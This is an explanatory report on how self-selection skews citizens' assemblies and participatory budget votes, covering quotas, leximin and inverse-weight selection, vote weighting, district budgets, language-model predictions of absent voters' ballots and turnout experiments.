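Interviewees who distrusted politics assumed that "the system" was behind the G1000 and the G100, even though civic groups independent of government ran both. Those who doubted that an event would have any effect wanted some sign that the message would reach people outside the room, though none expected the results to bind the government.

The study includes only people who agreed to an interview, which lasted between 45 minutes and two hours. It therefore misses people who refuse both assemblies and interviews, and they may well be the most distrustful. Jacquet also chose interviewees for variety. The study is good evidence of the range of reasons, but not of how common each one is.

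### Education among volunteers

In *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, Nick Gill and Tom Lord of the Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit that recruits assembly members, examined who responded to two of the foundation's mailings. One was for an assembly on UK democracy run by University College London (UCL), and the other for an assembly on the arts in Coventry. The table compares the respondents with the 2011 census, in which about 27% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales had a qualification above secondary-school level.

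| | UCL assembly | Coventry assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| People who responded | 344 | 253 |
| Share with higher qualifications, relative to the census | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Share with the lowest qualifications or none, relative to the census | 0.31 times | About 0.4 times |

Dividing 2.2 by 0.31 suggests that people with higher qualifications were about seven times as likely to volunteer for the UCL assembly as those with the lowest qualifications. In Coventry they were about five times as likely. These ratios are approximate. The census was ten years old, so some of the apparent skew in the UCL assembly may reflect rising education levels. Gill and Lord also ran no significance tests. Still, the gaps are large and similar in both cases.

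The Sortition Foundation had sometimes used the deprivation of a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for education. The UCL data suggest that this works badly. After the foundation sent extra letters to poorer areas, respondents came from rich and poor areas in almost the right proportions, but more than half of those from the most deprived 30% of areas had higher qualifications. If seats had been reserved for people from poor neighbourhoods, many would have gone to graduates. Gill and Lord contrast this with a figure of about 5% for deprived areas in general, but that figure is the share of areas with good education scores, not the share of residents with higher qualifications, so the real gap is probably smaller.

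Ballangé (2025) studied the European Citizens' Panels of 2021 and 2022 in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*. She argues that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow when assemblies cover larger territories, especially if the subject is complex.

### The volunteers for Climate Assembly UK

The Sortition Foundation recruited members for Climate Assembly UK, which had 110 seats for residents aged 16 and over. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues analysed 1,715 of its volunteers, excluding 12 others whose gender had no matching category in their comparison survey. The 1,715 had an average selection chance of 6.4%.

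Highly educated people were the most over-represented among the volunteers. Older people, city residents, men and non-white people also volunteered at higher rates, in decreasing order of effect, as did residents of South West England. The researchers estimated that the volunteers least likely to come forward, given their characteristics, had a 0.78% chance of doing so, about a quarter of the average.

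The largest gap was in attitudes to climate change. Only 4 of the volunteers said they were "not at all concerned" about it. A proportional share for people with this view would have been 6.5 of the 110 seats, which implies that they were about 5.9% of the public. If so, roughly 3,500 of the 60,000 people invited held this view, and only about 0.1% of them volunteered, around one twenty-fifth of the average rate.

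If the organisers had drawn the panel at random from the volunteers, there would have been about a 77% chance that it included nobody who was unconcerned. Even if all four unconcerned volunteers had been selected, the group would have been under-represented. At the same response rate, the organisers would have needed to invite almost 100,000 people to find six or seven such volunteers, and more to have any choice among them. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have invited many more people.

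### Quotas

A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of seats for a group, such as 19 to 21 women on a 40-person panel. Organisers usually set quotas for several characteristics at once, so a young woman without a degree counts towards the quotas for women, young people and non-graduates. They allow a small range for each quota because there may be no panel with exactly the right number in every category.

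Quotas give volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of selection than other volunteers. If 20 women and 80 men volunteer for ten seats, and five must go to women, each woman has a 25% chance and each man about 6%. If everyone had the same chance, the panel would on average be 80% men, like the group of volunteers.

### Selection in inverse proportion to participation probability

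Suppose organisers invite 30,000 people of type A and 30,000 of type B. If 1% of As and 4% of Bs accept, 300 As and 1,200 Bs volunteer. If the organisers then draw 110 volunteers at random, each volunteer has a 7.3% chance of selection. The panel has on average 22 As and 88 Bs, even though the organisers invited equal numbers of each.

Flanigan and colleagues propose to correct this by giving each volunteer a chance in inverse proportion to their participation probability, q:

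volunteer's chance of a seat = number of seats × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q for all volunteers)

For type A, 1/q is 1/0.01, or 100, so each type A volunteer stands for 100 invited people. For type B, it is 1/0.04, or 25, so each volunteer stands for 25. The sum over all volunteers is 300 × 100 + 1,200 × 25, or 60,000, the number of people invited.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 30,000 | 30,000 |
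| Participation probability | 1% | 4% |
| Volunteers | 300 | 1,200 |
| Seats in a simple random draw | 22 | 88 |
| Each volunteer's chance with inverse weights | 18.3% | 4.6% |
| Seats with inverse weights | 55 | 55 |

An invited person of either type now has the same overall chance of reaching the panel, because 1% × 18.3% and 4% × 4.6% both equal about 0.18%.

The second stage turns these individual chances into a lottery over whole panels, each with exactly 110 members and roughly the right number from each group. For the Climate Assembly UK volunteers, every group's expected number of seats was within one seat of its proportional share. Because seats can't be split, the actual number could be up to five away, a wider margin than organisers' quotas usually allow.

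### Estimating participation without data on refusers

To use inverse weights, organisers need to know how likely each volunteer was to accept. They know the age and education of the people who volunteered, but not of those who never replied. Flanigan and colleagues fill this gap with a survey of the general population. For Climate Assembly UK, they used data on 1,915 people from the 2016 European Social Survey.

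Suppose graduates are 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, and 2.9% of everyone invited accepts. Graduates then accept at twice the average rate, or 5.8%. Non-graduates are 70% of the population and 40% of the volunteers, so their rate is 2.9% × 40/70, or about 1.7%. The calculation requires no information about the individuals who refused.

To handle several characteristics together, the researchers start with a baseline probability and multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1 for each characteristic:

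q = baseline × education factor × age factor × region factor × ...

The baseline participation probability for Climate Assembly UK was 8.8%. If someone's education factor were 0.5, their region factor 0.6 and all the others 1, their probability would be 2.6% (8.8% × 0.5 × 0.6). A program finds the factors that best explain how the volunteers differ from the survey sample. It also allows for some people in the survey being willing to volunteer if invited.

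The formula assumes that a characteristic reduces participation by the same proportion regardless of a person's other characteristics. Gill and Lord's data cast some doubt on this. For the UCL assembly, the share of respondents with low qualifications was 0.31 times the population figure overall, but only 0.16 times among non-white people, so low education seems to have discouraged non-white people about twice as much as people overall. Coventry did not show the same pattern, and the numbers were small.

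If organisers misestimate participation probabilities, they will give each type the wrong number of seats. In the example, if the organisers thought that type B's participation probability was 2% instead of 4%, they would give about 73 seats to Bs and 37 to As.

Flanigan and colleagues also ran a simulation with an artificial population of 60 million people. With 60,000 invitations, inverse weights gave everyone almost the same chance of reaching the panel. The Sortition Foundation's program at the time gave some people less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery, and others up to 1.3 times that chance. The simulation assumed that the estimated participation probabilities were correct, so it did not test how well the method predicts who will volunteer.

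### The leximin method

The Sortition Foundation's older program used a greedy method, which filled seats one at a time by choosing at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement called leximin. It uses a lottery over panels that meet the quotas, designed to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on.

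Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the panel must have one man, one woman, one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are three male graduates, one female graduate, one male non-graduate and one female non-graduate. Only four panels meet the quotas. The female non-graduate can serve with any of the three male graduates, or the female graduate can serve with the male non-graduate.

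A simple greedy method might start with the non-graduates, because they are scarcer, pick one of the two at random, and then add someone who completes the panel. Leximin gives each of the four panels an equal chance.

| Volunteer | Chance with this greedy method | Chance with leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Each male graduate | 17% | 25% |
| Female graduate | 50% | 25% |
| Male non-graduate | 50% | 25% |
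| Female non-graduate | 50% | 75% |

Leximin raises the lowest chance of selection from 17% to 25%. That minimum can't go higher, because raising the male graduates' chances would leave less than 25% for the panel without them. The female non-graduate has a very high chance only because three of the four valid panels include her.

Real assemblies have far too many possible panels to list. The program therefore starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until no other panel would help. In tests on ten real assemblies in Europe and North America, this took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary computer.

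In nine of the ten assemblies, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under leximin. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance.

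The volunteers who had almost no chance of selection tended to have many over-represented characteristics at once. In an assembly like Climate Assembly UK, that might mean an older male graduate in a city. Such people volunteer more often, which might justify a somewhat lower chance of selection, but not a gap as large as the older method produced. In a typical assembly, its lowest chance was more than 100 times smaller than the average. When 2% to 5% of people accept, even someone certain to volunteer is only 20 to 50 times as likely to do so as the average person.

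Leximin made selection fairer to individual volunteers, but it did not necessarily make panels more representative. Both methods have to meet the same quotas. In the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues (2021) compared how well the methods represented combinations of a few characteristics, the two did about equally well.

Leximin has a practical advantage over inverse weights because it does not need estimates of who was likely to volunteer. Organisers can also show people how it works. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that they had a 4.7% chance of being selected. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used leximin to select more than 40 panels.

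### What quotas cannot repair

No selection method can seat people who did not volunteer. If a group's quota requires six members and only four have volunteered, the organisers have to invite more people or relax the quota. Climate Assembly UK had this problem with people who were unconcerned about climate change.

A panel can meet every quota and still be missing some combinations of characteristics. Gill and Lord found that nobody who responded in Coventry was both Black and without qualifications. The panel could still have had the right number of Black members and the right number of members without qualifications, but these would have been different people. Organisers could set a quota for an important combination, but not for every combination. Six characteristics with three categories each have 729 combinations, several times the number of seats in most assemblies.

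The most persistent difficulty is that people who accept can differ from people who refuse in ways that nobody measured. Suppose half of the 30,000 As in the earlier example trust the government and half do not. The trusting half accept at 1.6% and the distrustful half at 0.4%, which still averages 1%, so 240 trusting As and 60 distrustful As volunteer. Type A gets its correct 55 seats, but on average 44 go to trusting people and 11 to distrustful people, instead of 27 or 28 to each. Quotas, inverse weights and leximin all leave this skew in place if they use only a person's type, because they give every A who volunteers the same chance of selection.

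A better match on age or education helps only to the extent that those characteristics are related to trust. This is the main reason to doubt that a balanced panel has the same opinions as the public. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, expresses a similar doubt, saying that organisers use quotas to "supposedly compensate" for a very unrepresentative group of volunteers.

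Compulsory service, as on a trial jury, would remove most self-selection. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Equality by Lot, 2017) reports that supporters of sortition disagree about it. Those who want large juries to decide on laws favour making service almost compulsory so that the members accurately represent the public. Others think it would be disastrous to conscript people into a legislature where they have to take a full part in debates. The right choice may depend on the task, since listening to arguments and voting requires less of an unwilling member than drafting policy does.

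### Quotas on attitudes

If volunteers' opinions are skewed, organisers can ask about those opinions and set quotas for them too. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-person panel in Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

Climate Assembly UK shows why balancing a panel by attitude can be worthwhile. A draw balanced only by age, sex, education and similar characteristics would probably have included none of the four unconcerned volunteers, because there were so few in any group. A quota for unconcerned people could have brought in up to four. Even members too few to outvote the rest can raise objections that the others would not have thought of.

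Balance also affects whether people outside the panel accept the result. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people in which a decision seemed more legitimate when a randomly selected panel was involved. Even small imbalances in the panel's make-up substantially reduced this benefit, and larger ones could remove it. People who oppose climate policy might reasonably dismiss an assembly that includes no one who shares their view.

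Attitude quotas are harder to set accurately than age quotas. A census records people's ages, but only a survey can estimate how many people are unconcerned about climate change. Surveys also have non-response, and a differently worded question could produce a different quota. If the survey missed unconcerned people for the same reasons the assembly did, the quota for them would be too low.

Volunteers may also lie to improve their chances of selection. In Climate Assembly UK, the average volunteer had a 6.4% chance of a seat, but someone in a category with fewer volunteers than seats would be almost certain to get one. A keen environmentalist who guessed that too few unconcerned people had volunteered could claim to be unconcerned, and no document would disprove it. Gölz and colleagues cite recent research on volunteers' incentives to misrepresent themselves. Organisers can reduce the risk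 by asking about attitudes before they reveal which categories are short of volunteers.

Opinion quotas are also open to an objection in principle, because assembly members are supposed to listen to evidence and be willing to change their minds, and people who know they were chosen for an opinion may feel obliged to defend it. The objection seems weaker if the organisers do not tell members which category they filled, since the quota would then balance the views people start with and leave them free to change.

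Organisers who use attitude quotas must decide which attitudes to balance, and a quota for climate concern does not guarantee a balance of views on taxes or trust in government. Each added quota also makes it harder to give volunteers similar chances of selection. Attitude quotas are therefore easiest to justify when the subject clearly puts off people with a particular view, as it did for Climate Assembly UK. Organisers can check for this by including the attitude question on the registration form and comparing volunteers' answers with those from a good survey. If the answers are similar, the quota adds little.

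### Replacing members who drop out

Months can pass between the selection of a panel and its first meeting, and some members drop out. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates in 22 Canadian assemblies and three in the United States, and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education were more likely to drop out. The researchers suspect that people with less money find it harder to deal with an illness, a childcare problem or a late change to a work schedule. Many of the groups with higher dropout rates are also hard to recruit, so dropouts can undo some of the balance that the quotas achieved.

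Organisers usually choose alternates in advance, because it is too late to find new members on the first day. Some select a complete second panel in the same way as the first and pay its members to attend the opening. Others select extra members from the groups they expect to have the most dropouts.

Alternates chosen in the same proportions as the panel may not match the members who drop out. Suppose a panel has 20 young members, each with a 20% chance of dropping out, and 80 older members, each with a 5% chance. On average, it will lose four people from each group. If the organisers choose eight alternates in the same proportions as the panel, only one or two will be young, so two or three of the young members' seats will stay empty or go to older people.

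Assos and colleagues' method uses past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. A program then simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and finds the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. It considers each alternate's full combination of characteristics, so it accounts for cases where one young non-graduate would help with two quotas.

In simulations where the program knew the true dropout chances and chose half as many alternates as panel members, it restored the quotas about as well as if the organisers had waited to see who dropped out and then chosen replacements from all the remaining volunteers.

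When tested on the actual dropouts from the three American assemblies, the method performed best in one, where its estimated chances of dropping out fitted well. In the other two, the estimates fitted badly and a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, although one of these assemblies lost only one member and so provided little evidence. Both versions generally did better than choosing alternates by scaled-down quotas, so organisers could benefit from considering combinations of characteristics even without good predictions.

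Better records would probably improve the predictions. The researchers had data from 25 assemblies but could use only seven to estimate members' chances of dropping out, mostly because the organisers had not all recorded the same characteristics. The data also lacked some details that organisers believe matter, such as how far each member lived from the meeting.

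## Weighting votes and estimating the views of people who did not vote

Organisers of a citizens' assembly can correct a skew when they choose the panel. A budget vote or a Polis conversation has no selection stage, because anyone eligible can take part. Any correction has to come afterwards, either by giving some votes more weight or by estimating what the people who did not take part would have chosen.

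### Post-stratification

Suppose a city has 100,000 adults who own their homes and 100,000 who rent. If 3,000 owners (3%) and 1,000 renters (1%) vote on the budget, owners make up 75% of the voters but only half of the adults.

Post-stratification is the simplest correction. It gives every voter in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the voters

An owner's weight is 50/75, or 0.67, and a tenant's is 50/25, or 2. The 3,000 owners then count as 2,000 voters, and so do the 1,000 tenants. Selecting assembly members in inverse proportion to how likely they were to participate uses the same arithmetic. In that case the weights change each volunteer's chance of a seat, but everyone on the panel still has one vote.

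Weighting increases random error, because half the result now depends on only 1,000 people. The usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 4,000 and their squares to 5,333, so the effective sample size is 3,000, a quarter less than the number of voters. This loss hardly matters when thousands of people vote. But if tenants were only 5% of the voters, each would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would fall by 81%. A Polis conversation with 200 participants would then be no more precise than a random sample of 38. This formula counts only random error, while Meng's version also counts any skew that remains.

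### Raking

A city may want to correct for several characteristics at once. Post-stratification then requires a population figure for every combination, such as tenants under 45 without a degree, and at least a few voters in each. Raking requires only the totals for each characteristic. With two characteristics, the city weights the votes to match the totals for the first, then adjusts the weights to match the totals for the second. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so the city repeats both until the weighted votes match both sets of totals.

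In the table, 100 people vote in a city where half the adults are tenants and half are under 45.

| Group | Votes cast | After matching home ownership | After matching age | After repeating both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, 45 and over | 50 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| Owners under 45 | 25 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Tenants, 45 and over | 10 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| Tenants under 45 | 15 | 30.0 | 32.1 | 31.7 |

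The final figures match both totals, but so would other figures. If each of the four groups contained a quarter of the city's adults, there would also be equal numbers of owners and tenants, and of younger and older people. Raking preserves the relationship between age and home ownership found among the voters. If younger owners are especially unlikely to vote, beyond what their age and ownership each explain, they will still be underrepresented after raking.

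### When weighting makes the error larger

Both methods also assume that, within each group, people who vote have the same opinions as people who don't. Suppose a new sports hall is supported by 40% of the city's owners, among voters and non-voters alike, and by 50% of its tenants, so true support is 45%. The table shows the results if the tenants who vote are typical of all tenants, and if they are more likely to support the hall than tenants who don't vote.

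| | 50% of voting tenants back the hall | 70% of voting tenants back the hall |
|---|---|---|
| True support in the city | 45% | 45% |
| Unweighted vote | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45% | 55% |

Weighting gives exactly the right answer when the voting tenants are typical of tenants, but when they are keener on the hall, it increases the error from 2.5 points to 10 and turns a defeat for the hall into a victory.

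The unweighted vote contains two errors that partly cancel out. Tenants are underrepresented, which lowers measured support by 2.5 points. But the tenants who vote are 20 points more favourable than tenants overall, and because they are a quarter of voters, this raises measured support by 5 points. Weighting removes the first error but doubles the influence of the tenants who voted, so the second error grows to 10 points. In this city, weighting improves the result only if support among voting tenants is between 40% and about 53%.

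To check whether tenants who voted hold the same views as those who did not, the city would have to ask a random sample of tenants who stayed away. The two groups may well differ in a budget vote. If the supporters of one project go door to door on a rented estate, most of the tenants who vote may be people they persuaded. The Household Pulse survey's estimate of vaccination still had a large error after weighting by education and race. According to Dartmouth's account of the Twitter study, the mix of people who speak up varies by topic, even on a platform whose users stay the same. Weights that worked for a vote on parks might therefore fail for one on policing. The Dartmouth researchers' method of estimating this bias works only where a representative survey on the same topic already exists.

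Weighting is most useful when the characteristic used is related both to whether people vote and to what they want, and when the voters in each group are fairly typical of that group. Weighting by a characteristic unrelated to opinion increases random error without correcting any bias.

### Weighted results in practice

No city appears to have weighted ballots by voters' age, income or home ownership in a binding participatory budget, although local rules vary too much to be certain. McDonough lists seven ways in which European cities try to stop wealthier areas and residents from dominating, including outreach, paper ballots and selection by lot, but none of them changes how much a ballot counts.

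Weighting is easier to defend in a consultation, because officials can compare the raw and adjusted results before they decide, as they could with Austin's 2020 survey. Goel has since suggested an alternative to statistical balancing. According to Stanford Engineering, his team wants to identify "opinion minorities", groups of respondents who made similar choices whatever their demographics, and report their views to decision-makers. This would preserve minority views that could be lost in an average, but only if some of the people who hold them had responded.

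South Korea's national participatory budget has ranked projects by giving equal weight to a survey of the general public and a vote by a representative citizens' committee. The International Observatory on Participatory Democracy (OIDP), a network of local governments and other organisations, describes the scheme in its *2020 Award "Best Practice in Citizen Participation"*. Statistical sampling produced a committee balanced by gender, age, region, occupation and education. Its members attended preparatory sessions and met four times to choose the final candidate projects. The finance ministry then surveyed the public about these projects.

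An earlier description by OIDP mentions a committee of 400 people and another 2,000 voters. If groups of those sizes each determined half the result, one committee member's vote would count as much as the votes of five members of the public. The extra weight would reward members for the time they had spent studying the projects, and a demographic skew in the survey could affect only half the ranking. But the ministry used the ranking only as an advisory reference when drafting the budget.

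The scheme has changed since then. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026 that the panel would grow from about 300 to about 600 members and that the government would recruit openly as well as from existing pools. Open recruitment lets in more people but also brings back self-selection. In June 2026, SBS Star's *Government Receives 381.3 Billion Won Request for 2027 Participatory Budgeting* quoted an official who described a decision based on both the panel's preference vote and each project's "policy conditions."

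### One person, one vote

In a binding vote, the weights in the example above would make one resident's ballot count three times as much as a neighbour's. Many voters would see that as a breach of "one person, one vote". A supporter of weighting could reply that unweighted voting already gives tenants, as a group, a third of the influence of an equal number of owners. The two sides disagree about whether equality should apply to the people who vote or to everyone the decision affects. Equality among everyone affected is a reasonable aim, but weighting achieves it only nominally if the 1,000 tenants who vote are unrepresentative of the 100,000 they decide for.

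Weighting would also require the city to link each ballot to personal information, which Somerville deliberately avoided. If the city relied on voters' own answers, an owner who claimed to be a tenant could triple the weight of their vote.

Weighting by district avoids most of these problems, because the city usually knows where voters live. *How to deal with city districts*, a guide for organisers who use the method of equal shares, explains how it could work. Suppose two districts have 20,000 residents each, 1,000 people vote in the first and 2,000 in the second, and the budget is €300,000. Each voter normally controls €100, so the first district's voters control €100,000 and the second's €200,000. To correct for turnout, the city would give each district €150,000 and divide it equally among that district's voters, so that each voter controls €150 in the first district and €75 in the second.

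In Warsaw's 2022 vote, turnout ranged from 3.2% of residents in one district to 10% in another, so without a correction for turnout, residents of the second would have had about three times as much influence per head. But the guide also gives reasons not to make this correction. Without it, a district gains money when more of its residents vote, so its leaders have a reason to encourage them. The correction removes that incentive, because extra voters only divide the same sum into smaller shares. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for counting voters equally, but notes that a city could choose to correct for turnout.

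### District and reserved budgets

Many cities get a similar effect without changing anyone's ballot. Under Warsaw's rules, 0.5% of city spending goes to the participatory budget, and the city fixes each district's pool in advance, so a district gets its money however few of its residents vote. If two districts have the same budget per resident, but turnout is 3.2% in one and 10% in the other, the first has about three times as much money per voter. In financial terms, fixed pools are post-stratification by district, but residents may accept them more readily because they compete only with neighbours whose votes count the same as theirs.

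The correction has the same limit. A fixed budget protects a district from being outvoted by other districts, but property owners in the district can still outvote tenants.

Fixed budgets can also block popular projects. In Warsaw's 2021 vote, new plants for Modlińska Street received 12,463 votes and would have cost 435,000 zloty. New pavement for the same street received 1,932 votes and cost 630,000. The city funded the pavement but not the plants because the pavement fell under the budget of one district, Białołęka, while the plants fell under the citywide budget. Even in Białołęka, the plants received more than twice as many votes as the pavement.

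Faliszewski and colleagues simulated a single citywide vote under equal shares as an alternative. They credited the cost of each winning project to the people who had voted for it, added up the credit in each district, and compared it with the district's share of all voters. The two differed by 41% on average in Warsaw's existing system and by 20% in the simulated vote. Because the comparison uses each district's number of voters, a system that deliberately protects districts with low turnout will look worse.

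Other places reserve money or winning positions:

- The City of Paris (2020) described reserving €30 million a year, or 30% of the investment money involved, for working-class neighbourhoods. It also spent €100,000 on having community organisations help residents there develop proposals and see them through to the vote.
- The Département de la Dordogne, in south-western France, set rules in 2023 that chose the top three projects in each canton, a small electoral district, and kept a separate €50,000 for youth projects.

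These rules decide where the money goes or what kind of project it pays for, but not who chooses. Better-off residents of a poor neighbourhood might cast most of its votes, just as more than half of the people from deprived areas who responded to the UCL assembly's invitation were graduates. Even so, a park in a poor neighbourhood can benefit people who never voted for it, and no weighting of opinions can guarantee such a benefit.

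A draft resolution of Kraków City Council, by contrast, gives more money to districts with higher turnout. It sets aside 80% of the budget for district projects and divides 30% of that according to each district's turnout the year before. The other 70% follows a fixed formula. Suppose two districts would receive equal amounts under the formula and had turnouts of 5% and 10%. If the turnout portion is proportional to turnout, they will get 45% and 55% of their combined funding. This rewards districts for bringing out voters, but it also costs a district money if its residents face more obstacles to voting.

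### Language models as stand-ins for absent voters

Weighting makes the tenants who voted count for those who didn't. A more elaborate approach is to predict a ballot for each person who didn't vote. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested whether language models could do this, using the 2023 budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland. In that vote, 1,703 people helped allocate 50,000 Swiss francs by each dividing 10 points among at least three of 33 projects.

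The researchers could link 505 of these voters to a survey from before the vote. It covered their age, education and politics, the kinds of project they supported, and what they wanted from the result. The researchers gave a language model each person's profile and the list of projects, and asked which projects such a person would prefer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They also tried an easier task with five invented projects and 3,314 survey respondents, and a still easier one with two-candidate US presidential elections.

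The researchers scored the predictions by comparing ballots one pair of projects at a time. If a voter ranked a football pitch above a herb garden, the model's predicted ballot had to do the same to count as agreement. Agreement averaged 84.5% for the US elections, 28% for the five invented projects and 5.7% for the real budget vote. The test is demanding, since a ballot that supports four of 33 projects implies at least 116 such preferences. The US figure is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two candidates would be right half the time and the profiles included party and ideology.

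All six models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, so newer models might do better. But a small neural network trained on the voters' data was only 1.7% more accurate than the language models, which suggests that much of the problem was the limited information in the profiles. Accuracy fell most, by 18.1%, when the researchers removed what people had said about the kinds of project they supported. A city would rarely have this information about non-voters, and if it could persuade them to answer a survey about the kinds of project they support, it could ask them about the actual projects instead.

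The models did better at predicting which projects would win. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, agreement with the real outcome averaged 69.9%, well above the figure for the greedy rule. Cheap projects need little support to win under these rules, and individual errors can cancel out when votes are totaled. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out, though, and the models were less accurate for people who prioritized projects for the elderly. Predicted ballots therefore depend on much the same assumption as weighting, that people who did not vote want the same things as voters with similar profiles.

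To imitate abstention, the researchers took 252 voters who had also answered a second survey after the vote. They identified those with low digital skills, low engagement or low trust in institutions, removed their ballots, and replaced some of them with the models' predictions. They measured recovery as

recovery = (agreement with AI ballots − agreement without them) / (1 − agreement without them)

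Agreement here means how closely the winners matched those chosen by all 252 people. Replacing 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than replacing randomly chosen voters did. Across the three groups, AI ballots corrected an average of only 0.71 more projects under equal shares, and 0.47 more under the greedy rule, than they did for random voters. Everyone in the test had voted, and people with low engagement who vote and fill in two surveys may want different things from those who stay at home.

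In the same study, about 84% of the winning projects under equal shares still won when 80% of voters abstained, even without AI ballots. The researchers removed real voters at random and repeated this 40 times, so the result, like that of Fairstein and colleagues, does not cover cases where some kinds of voters abstain more than others.

### Consent

Voters decide to take part, and they can choose differently from what their age, politics or past answers would suggest, so even an accurate prediction of someone's vote is not a vote. If a city cast predicted ballots for residents without asking them, those residents would have decided neither whether to vote nor how, and the higher turnout figure would make the result appear to have support that nobody gave.

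Majumdar and colleagues intend stand-ins for people who would like to take part but face a barrier, such as poor digital skills. They say they do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and they accept that those people may not want a stand-in. In practice the two groups are hard to tell apart. The study treats low trust as a barrier, but some Belgians turned down invitations to citizens' assemblies because they distrusted politics, and casting a ballot in their name would override that refusal.

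The objection is weaker if residents choose to use an AI assistant and approve the ballot it prepares before that ballot is counted. They would be voting with help, much as they might after reading a voting guide. But this could reach only people who had heard of the vote and were willing to set up the assistant.

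## Outreach, payment and easier ways to take part

Outreach, payment and easier voting are meant to bring in people who would otherwise stay away and let them give their own views, rather than compensate for their absence as weighting and predicted ballots do. Each measure may raise turnout, reduce skew, or both.

### Reminders by email and text message

The best evidence on reminders comes from Rio Grande do Sul's budget vote in June 2014. *A Get-Out-the-Vote Experiment on the World’s Largest Participatory Budgeting Vote in Brazil* (Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon, 2017) reports a test of reminders run with the state government on 43,384 people. All had voted online in the previous two years and had given both an email address and a phone number.

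The researchers divided these people at random into four equal groups. One group received nothing, and the other three received emails and a text message in the days around the vote. One set of messages gave only practical information. Another added that voting was a chance to make the government work on the voter's priorities. The third mentioned a lottery with a prize of 1 million reais, which every voter could already enter.

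| Message | Online turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Information only | 28.1% |
| Information and the public benefit | 27.3% |
| Information and the lottery | 26.5% |

On average, the messages raised turnout by 4.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. The lottery message did worst, although people in that group received an extra email by mistake. More of the lottery emails may have gone to spam, or people may have trusted them less. Peixoto and colleagues show in their supplementary materials that voting rose sharply after each email but did not clearly rise after the text message.

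The experiment counted only online votes, so some people who responded might otherwise have voted on paper. The researchers planned to check for this at polling places, but most of those they visited had no list of voters available. They think few people switched from paper, because everyone in the sample had already used the online system.

The researchers could not tell whether the reminders reduced skew, because they did not have the voters' ages, incomes or education. They compared the voters' choices instead, and found no significant difference between voters who had received messages and those who had not, either in the kinds of spending they supported or in the cost of the projects they chose.

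This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only about 17% of the voters in the groups that received messages (4.7 out of 27.3) voted because of them. If support for health spending had been 19 points higher among these extra voters than among the rest, overall support in those groups would have risen by only about 3 points. Peixoto and colleagues calculate that a gap of that size is about the smallest they could reliably have detected. The experiment rules out very large differences, but it could have missed a gap of 5 or 10 points, which could change a close result.

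The reminders also went only to people who had voted before. They produced about 1,500 extra votes, just over 0.1% of the 1.3 million cast statewide. Most non-voters had never heard of the vote, and reminders sent only to past voters cannot reach them. New York has sent residents text messages showing their nearest polling place, but Peixoto writes in *Techniques and Technologies for Mobilizing Citizens* that little is known about the effects of such efforts outside ordinary elections.

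### Online voting

Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the internet on participation*, studied a larger change in the same state, the introduction of online voting. They asked more than 22,000 internet voters whether they would have taken part without the online option. They estimate that online voting raised total turnout by 8.2% in relative terms, which would take a turnout of 14% to about 15%. Most online voters were new participants, and only 36.9% said they would have voted anyway. These results rely on people's own accounts of what they would have done, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

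People who voted only because they could do so online tended to be younger, richer and better educated. They were also more often male and used social media more, so they were not a cross-section of the state.

A measure that attracts such people can increase skew even if it also brings in some of the people who were missing. In the table, a town where 40% of adults are graduates introduces online voting and gains 300 voters.

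| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Graduates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters before | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| New voters | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| Voters after | 840 | 460 | 65% |

The number of voters rises by 30%, and more non-graduates vote than before. But the skew towards graduates grows from 20 points to 25, because graduates make up a larger share of the new voters than of the old ones. If half of the new voters had been graduates, the skew would have shrunk to 18 points, even though graduates would still have been over-represented among them.

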